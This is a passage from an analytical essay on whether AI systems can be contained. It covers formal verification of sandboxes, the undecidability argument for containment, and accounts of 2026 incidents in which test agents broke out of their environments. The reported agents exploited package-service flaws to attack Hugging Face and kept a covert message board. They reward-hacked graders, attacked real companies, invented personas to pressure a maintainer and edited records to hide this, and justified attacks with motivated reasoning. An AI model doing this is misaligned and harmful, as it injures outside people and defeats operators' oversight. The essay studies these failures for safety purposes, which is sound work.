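| Adviser scored as if people follow its advice | 5, for persuasion only | It can still gain from what happens after people approve |
| Scientist AI | 5, if the design works | Real training stays close enough to the ideal, and nobody uses its answers to run an agent |
| General model that designs things for people to build | None for certain | Premise 5 depends on its training, and people have to judge effects they may not foresee |
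| Any tool in a loop that carries out its answers | None because it is a tool | It has become an agent, though a narrow one may still fail premise 2 |

The drug system belongs in the first row if it learned only from old records of binding and toxicity. Once its own test results feed back into its training, premise 2 becomes less secure, even though the two chemists are just as careful, and premise 5 depends on whether anything other than a better molecule can raise the score.

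## Whether a container can be proved closed

Even a system that models its container, searches well and has a reason to leave will stay inside if there is no way out. If operators could prove that their container has no escape routes, premise 4 would be false and the argument would fail for that container. Unlike a checklist, such a proof would not depend on anybody having thought of the routes.

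### What a proof about a program establishes

Engineers can prove things about software using *formal verification*. Suppose the drug company wants to be sure that the robot's controller never writes outside the memory reserved for a recipe. This memory has 1,000 slots, numbered 0 to 999. The file reader copies characters into the slots one at a time and keeps a count, *i*, of how many it has copied. There are far too many possible files for the company to test them all.

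A proof can cover every possible file by using an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Here the invariant is that *i* is between 0 and 1,000 and the reader has changed nothing outside the slots. At the start, *i* is 0 and the reader has changed nothing. If *i* is less than 1,000, the reader puts the next character in slot *i*, which exists, and adds one to *i*, so the invariant is still true. If *i* is 1,000, the reader stops. The invariant therefore holds for files of any length, including files that nobody has imagined.

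If the programmer had set the limit at 1,001 by mistake, the proof would fail at *i* = 1,000, because no slot has that number. A failed proof can lead engineers to a flaw, although it may just mean that they haven't found the right invariant.

For real programs, a proof checker such as Lean or Rocq checks every step of a proof that a stated property, the *specification*, holds for every input under a stated model of the machine. The specification in this example covers only memory. If the controller has a forgotten feature that runs certain text as a command, the odd string still works even though the proof is correct.

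### From 20 person-years to a few weeks

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls other programs' access to memory and devices, so a container could reasonably be built on one. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, verifying a million lines of code would take about 2,300 person-years, which explains why hardly anyone verified ordinary software.

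AI has greatly reduced the effort that formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the startup Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The team started with *fuzz tests*, small programs that run a library on many partly random inputs and check for crashes, and turned them into statements to prove. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks.

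The proofs cover 239 programs that test 123 libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each program, given any input under 64 MB, exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They apply to each program running as a single thread on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. The proofs do not cover everything the libraries can do, so they do not show that the libraries are safe.

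That is still far more than testing could establish, since the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. But a program can exit normally and still give the wrong answer. For example, an image library could satisfy the same property while turning every photograph into a black square.

The project also produced evidence for premise 4. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one that let certain inputs overflow a block of memory. Some of the proofs therefore hold only for the repaired programs, not for the versions people were using. For other test programs, Claude found no proof.

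Proofs can also cover more ambitious properties. In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues proved several security guarantees for the compiled code of the Signal messaging protocol in *AlphaProof Code* (2026). One guarantee, forward secrecy, means someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read old messages. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging rather than Signal's whole library.

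According to a news report quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), the same tool identified known flaws in older versions of Signal and showed that those versions could not pass verification. This check is important because a method that also approved the flawed versions could not be trusted.

An operator might hesitate to trust an AI system to prove that a container for AI systems is closed, since some theorem provers have learned to get false proofs past a checker. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore accept a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against a specification approved beforehand. Nobody has to read the approximately 6.5 million lines of proof their agents wrote, but people do have to trust Lean itself and the 26,000 lines that contain the specifications and the model of the processor.

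### What the proof leaves open

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that people should never call software "formally verified", only particular properties of it. He points out that seL4 and the verified compiler CompCert still had bugs after extensive peer review. Even with a correct proof, a container can fail in at least four ways.

The specification may be incomplete or wrong. Anthropic's project included an interpreter for part of Python, proved to follow a formal description of Python's behavior. No proof can show that the description matches what Python does, so the team tested the match by comparing the interpreter with the standard one on more than 1.7 million random programs. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases and that the rest were known edge cases. A container's specification has the same weakness, because its writers have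 to think of every kind of effect it should forbid, though not every way to cause that effect.

The hardware may also differ from its model. A model of a processor usually describes its memory and instructions, but not the heat or radio waves it gives off. Bostrom's radio transmitter could therefore operate inside a computer even if its software satisfies every theorem about it. A model that leaves out time can't rule out Lampson's slowdowns either. OpenNET's list of risks that Anthropic's proofs do not cover includes multithreading, code that a program loads while running, and anomalies in real hardware.

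Configuration mistakes are more ordinary. A proof that the controller is safe without a network connection no longer applies once a technician plugs in a cable. The proof also covers only one version of the software, so the company needs a new one after an update.

Finally, there are the people who read the outputs. The company could put a small verified program between the system and the chemists, and prove that it lets through only ten recipes in a strict format. This might well keep the odd string out, whatever the system does. But nobody has a formal definition of a recipe that two tired chemists will judge correctly, or of a molecule that does patients no harm. Keles argues more generally that correctness becomes harder to define the closer software gets to its users.

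### The claim that containment is undecidable

In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argue that total containment is impossible in principle. Their proof builds on the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly for every program and input. If one could, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite.

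The argument turns a checker for harm into a checker for halting:

1. Suppose there is a checker that takes any program and input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Choose any program T and any input for it.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on that input and then, if T stops, does something that harms people.
4. Running T is pure calculation and harms nobody, so the new program does harm exactly when T stops.
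5. Give the new program to the checker. If the checker reports harm, T stops. If it reports no harm, T runs forever.
6. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every program, which is impossible, so there can be no such checker.

For example, T could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. The checker's answer would then settle Goldbach's conjecture, which is that no such number exists.

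Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping a program whenever there is reason to predict it will harm people and letting it run otherwise. They assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program and has at least one way to harm people. Containing such a machine in their sense would require the impossible checker, so they conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable".

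### Why this does not settle the matter

The reduction is valid, but it shows only that no checker works for every program. The same argument applies to crashes, if the new program in step 3 crashes instead of harming people. So no checker can tell for every program whether it will crash, yet Claude proved that 239 particular programs don't. Alfonseca and colleagues explain that Turing's result does not make every program unpredictable. They also mention that it is undecidable whether an arbitrary program accepts exactly one password, but people can still check a particular password program.

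Another of their examples now illustrates this well. A *busy beaver* is, roughly, the program of a given size that runs longest before stopping. No method finds it for every size, and in 2021 about 40 very small programs still had to be resolved to get the answer for five-state machines. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge resolved all of them in a machine-checked proof, though the general problem remains undecidable.

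Turing's result also concerns idealized computers with unlimited memory. A real computer that receives no new input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. Whether it will stop is therefore decidable in principle, because an observer can wait to see which happens. In practice this takes too long. Even 64 bits of memory have 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states, which would take 585 years to go through at a billion per second.

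More importantly, a container doesn't have to judge every program correctly. The checker in the proof must stop all harmful programs and allow all harmless ones, but operators can instead allow only programs that come with a proof of safety. The theorem implies that they will then refuse some harmless programs, which may be a serious drawback but doesn't let a harmful program escape.

A container also doesn't have to predict what the system inside will do. Even the proof that containment is impossible relies on this, because step 4 assumes that any program T harms nobody while it runs in isolation. Similarly, the verified program in front of the chemists limits the list to ten recipes without analyzing the system that wrote them.

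Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification as limited to highly restricted programs and inputs. They argue that a superintelligence has a general-purpose programming language and powerful sensors, and takes the state of the world as its input. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could verify the superintelligence itself, but a much weaker reason to doubt that anyone could verify the container, which can be a small program with a narrow job.

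The result from Alfonseca and colleagues does apply to an operator who wants to release everything harmless that the system produces and have a machine decide each case. No machine can do that for all possible programs, and designs that people build raise the further problem that nobody can define harm precisely. Alfonseca and colleagues expect a practical method to have an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". An operator could accept that, much as engineers accept a small chance that a bridge will fail.

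### Containers in use

Most containers fall far short of this standard. A common choice is a *virtual machine*, software that imitates a complete computer to keep the programs inside it from reaching the real one. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester at the security firm Trail of Bits who expected GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, to defeat this kind of container. Seeing how often it succeeded, and how, removed the tester's remaining doubt. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much code open to attack, and that even a harmless feature such as a display adds more.

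This supports premise 4 for the usual products, but operators can remove features, and each one they remove leaves less code to attack and less to verify. A machine that only has to multiply matrices and return a short answer needs no display, and probably very little of an ordinary operating system.

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, blames that year's breaches at OpenAI on the operators as well as the software. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the one network channel they were allowed to use, but OpenAI's staff had also left a publicly known flaw unpatched and failed to act on an early warning.

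These failures need different remedies. A proof about the permitted channel might have ruled out the unknown flaws, if its specification covered the right effects, but no proof would have made anyone install the patch or respond to the warning. Judging by Green's evidence, a company that only replaced its sandbox with a verified one would still have had serious weaknesses.

### How probable true containment could be

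Eliezer Yudkowsky has asked what probability one could reasonably assign, under the best conditions, to a sandbox having contained an AI system, and whether it is closer to 20 percent or 80 percent. He assumes that the system has no rich output channel, since its answers can themselves influence the world. The question therefore covers a system that answers only "yes" or "no", but not one that produces the drug company's weekly list.

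A machine-checked proof for a small container on simple hardware protects the operators if the specification is complete, the hardware matches its model, the configuration is right and the proof checker is sound. If each condition has the same probability, given that the ones before it hold, that probability must be about 95 percent for all four to hold with 80 percent probability. If it is 67 percent, the probability that all four hold is about 20 percent.

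A figure of 67 percent seems too pessimistic for a purpose-built machine that several independent teams have examined, at least if the system inside knows no more physics than its operators. If the system might know more, the hardware is the hardest part to be confident about. But even 80 percent would be poor for a system that could do irreversible harm. Reaching 99 percent overall would require about 99.75 percent for each of the four parts.

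If skilled attackers search for a way out and fail, the operators should become more confident that the container is closed. How much more depends on how likely the attackers were to find a hole if there was one. The table shows the probability that the container is closed after a failed attack.

| Probability before the attack | Attackers would find 30% of holes | 90% of holes | 99% of holes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
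| 20% | 26% | 71% | 96% |
| 80% | 85% | 98% | 99.8% |

After a sufficiently good attack, it matters much less whether the operators started nearer to 20 or 80 percent. It is hard to know which column applies. Operators can estimate this by hiding known flaws in copies of the container and counting how many the attackers find, but these may be easier to find than the flaws that matter. The contained system may also be better at searching than any attacker the operators can safely employ. To make up for that, the operators can give the attackers the source code, the specification and much more time.

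Years of use without a known escape would be weaker evidence, because a leak can go unnoticed and the system may never have tried to leave. An escape from a similar container would lower the figure by an amount that depends on the cause. If somebody had plugged in the wrong cable, the operators of other containers could check their own cables. If the system had escaped through a physical effect that the hardware model left out, every proof based on that model would be in doubt until engineers worked out what else the model omitted.

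## What the breaches of 2026 show

Between July 21 and August 4, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real systems or people outside a test. In all three cases, the agents were doing a hacking exercise, and the testers had switched off safeguards that the companies' products normally have. How much these breaches reveal about other containers depends on what caused them.

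### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI, most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The filters that block dangerous requests in OpenAI's products were off, as was the second model that reviews risky actions. Each agent still ran in an isolated environment with no direct internet connection, but it could get software packages from an internal service that could fetch things from outside.

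On July 8, agents began to reach the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package service. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the solutions to their tasks. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into its systems, partly by using login details that people had left exposed online. They ran commands on 41 of the production "workers" that serve its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

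Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. The company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models. OpenAI discovered only on July 20, while investigating an alert about its own systems, that its agents were probably responsible.

These agents clearly had a model of their container. One of them tried to reach the internet, ran into OpenAI's network controls and then got round them. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the reasoning of another agent, from an earlier episode, as it noticed that its account had administrator rights. The agent had assumed that it lacked them, so it was correcting its model of the container from feedback.

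The agents also knew about each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unapproved message board they had built inside the package service. Like the file locks that Lampson's programs used to signal to each other, the service was not intended for messages.

It is less clear whether OpenAI should have foreseen the route. The flaw was new, but agents had already used a different flaw to reach the internet through the same service in May, and a team at OpenAI had noticed. In late June, agents took administrator control of the service. An alert on June 27 led staff to the message board, but the people on call advised that the test did not have to stop. The agents overloaded the service on July 4. OpenAI blocked the vulnerable paths it had found and resumed testing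 on July 7, but by the next day agents were getting out through another flaw.

This is the clearest example so far that blocking a list of routes does not ensure containment. It is weaker evidence that the escape was unforeseeable, because by July the operators had good reason to distrust the whole service, which they removed from the test environment after the breach. The unpatched flaw that Green criticized was part of a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19. OpenAI says that attack did not contribute to the one on Hugging Face.

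Both the task and the training made the agents more likely to break out. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

In training, one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI later reviewed the agents' written reasoning and found that attempts to probe and exploit their surroundings had become more frequent over a training run. This behavior is reward hacking, and it supports premise 5. Greenblatt's account of the incident itself also supports the premise. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym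 task, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it.

### Anthropic's capture-the-flag exercises

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic found that six of 141,006 test runs had involved attacks on outside systems, in three separate incidents (quoted in Willison, 2026). In August, it found a fourth incident among records that its first search had missed.

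In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a secret piece of data, the "flag", from a fictional organization's computer. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, which was false. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner, the firm Irregular. The instructions also did not say which systems were off limits, and Anthropic's safeguards against hacking were off, as is usual in such tests. Anthropic describes four outcomes:

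- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like that of the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into several outside accounts, then stopped when it recognized the name of a real company.
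- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abandon its task.

The designers knew the internet was a possible way out and mistakenly believed they had cut it off. These incidents therefore provide little evidence that models find routes nobody has imagined.

It is harder to tell whether the models represented their targets as real, and Anthropic changed its view. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased, after showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of computer output from the incident without the context. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded this after only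 1 percent of its actions. Mythos 5 could evidently recognize the real internet, but it mostly failed to do so during a task that required the internet to be fake.

The other two models Anthropic studied in depth behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target, because it could reach the company from the exercise and the names matched. In replays where Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

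The research model stopped by itself, but this is less of a success for alignment than it first appears. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which the model had stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays. If every further ten actions brought an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 actions to reach even odds. If the chances are not independent, it might never stop, and Anthropic does not know which is the case.

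The research model behaved very differently when the instructions offered a command for ending a broken exercise without penalty. It used the command in every replay, within four turns of losing its original target. Anthropic's evidence about training is less definite than OpenAI's. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training records, but these did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single cause.

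### AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5

From July 25 to 28, AISI ran a similar exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had turned off the developers' filters against hacking and deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. A virtual machine separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of it.

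Across ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine on July 28, and staff shut down all the runs within an hour.

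Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21 percent. According to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026), Anthropic judged the conduct to be severe overreach and dishonesty. Anthropic had found no attempts to conceal evidence in its own four incidents.

The agent used a connection it was allowed to use, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. AISI stresses that this was not an escape from a sandbox. The limit the agent passed existed only in the testers' intentions, so the case adds little evidence for premise 4. It adds more for premise 2, because the agent researched the maintainers and wrote messages designed to influence them. The persuasion failed, and a careful human reader stopped the code, as the drug company hopes its two chemists would. However, AISI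 warns that the margin was narrow in several cases.

The task again explains part of the behavior. In some runs, faulty instructions made the exercise seem impossible to solve within its intended scope. But AISI saw the same behavior in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

### Telling the model that the target is real

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", so it may have attacked because it thought nobody real was involved. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident with different information. Agents on long tasks periodically replace the record of their work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements suggesting or saying outright that the maintainer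 was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real.

They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator wrote the computer's responses, so nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it about the maintainer.

With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the exercise. With all 16 it still continued the attack in every one of 25 replays. The statements had changed its answers without changing its actions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the number of attacks fell to three in 25. An explicit prohibition therefore worked much better than the facts, although three violations in 25 is a poor record for a direct order. (With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere between about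 3 and 31 percent.)

The model often gave bad reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. It pointed to a project file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued that a proper exercise would never require attacking a stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They regard this as evidence of motivated reasoning, probably driven by the aim of finishing the task.

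Anthropic's replays of the malicious package incident show a similar pattern. Stronger evidence that the internet was real, given just before the model committed to the plan, raised the share of replays in which it said the internet was or might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. The model went ahead in about 45 percent of replays with or without that evidence. There was one apparent exception. When the computer's output included an explicit statement that the server was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

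Where the information appeared may explain why a single line worked there when 16 statements failed at AISI. Anthropic also inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 percent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent if it had taken three more turns since. AISI's statements were part of a long summary, and the model could take up to 50 turns after reading them. If so, a rule that operators give only at the start of a long task is much less effective than it appears when they test it on the next action.

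These replays begin when an attack is already planned or under way, so they probably overstate how readily the model would start one. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore also built 100 new simulated exercises, each with a clearly stated target. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of the runs. Among Anthropic's later models, Claude Opus 5 did so in 1 percent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent and Opus 5.5 in none.

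The rate for OpenAI's models rose instead, from 0 percent for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of its runs the model correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

The improvement at Anthropic is also uncertain. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the exercise was a test of its alignment in only 2 percent of runs, and the newer models did so much more often. The newer models may have attacked less because they were better aligned or because they recognized the test. The size of the improvement depends on the exercise. In Anthropic's own version, which could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so in roughly 30 percent.

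### Resourceful models or badly run tests

Some people see the breaches as proof that models now search for and find ways past limits they understand. The OpenAI case supports this view well, because an agent ran into a real barrier and the agents then found flaws that neither OpenAI nor the maker of the package service knew about. Training had also made such searches more frequent. Anthropic's incidents support the view much less, because the models were told, incorrectly, that they had no internet access.

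Others blame the tests. The agents had been assigned hacking tasks, so attacking a computer was the kind of action the testers had asked for, and the usual safeguards were off. In two of the three cases the agents had an open internet connection, by mistake or by design, and some of the exercises had no legitimate solution. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Dubach similarly argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that explanations are weak if they look only at the model, because a model acts through tools, permissions and security arrangements that people set up.

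OpenAI has the best evidence for this second view. When it repeated the exercise with the instructions and surrounding software of its products, the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in preliminary experiments. That is a very large effect for a change that doesn't alter the model, but it may not be enough for containment. If 1,200 agents would otherwise have attacked, a hundredfold reduction leaves 12, and if there is a message board, one agent that gets out can tell the others what it found.

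The test configuration probably explains most of where and when these breaches happened. It does not explain why Mythos 5 kept attacking after 16 statements that its target was real, or why it gave bad reasons that all supported the same conclusion. The breaches are still relevant to the argument about containment, because Anthropic's operators were sure that a route was closed when it was open. The argument is about the danger of this kind of misplaced confidence, although here a simple check of the connection would have corrected the mistake.

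The two readings imply different remedies. If bad configuration were the only cause, proper isolation and clear instructions would solve the problem. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. OpenAI's experience in early July supports that view, at least for containers that include a complicated shared service, because closing the known routes contained the agents for only about a day.

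### How far the cases generalize

All of these agents were general language models that could run commands on a computer, work for hours and learn from the results. Their task was to use their knowledge of networks and security flaws. A drug-discovery system trained only on records of binding and toxicity has none of these advantages. An oracle that returns a single word could not have carried out any of the attacks. The breaches are therefore weak evidence about whether narrow systems and oracles can be contained.

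We also can't tell from these breaches how often agents break out. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 21 percent of its runs at AISI, while Anthropic's first review found six such runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The second figure may be so much lower partly because most of those runs never had a working internet connection. Neither figure applies to an agent doing office work with its safeguards on.

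The known cases come from organizations that looked for breaches and chose to publish them, so they are not a random sample. Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the models' power. That seems unlikely for the largest case, because Hugging Face detected and announced the break-in before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

A larger worry is that some breaches may remain undiscovered. Anthropic later extended its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe, which is reassuring about its own tests. But the new monitors it tried out, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated. Victims may not notice breaches either. According to CyberScoop, two of the first three organizations that Claude models had broken into did not know until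 Anthropic told them.
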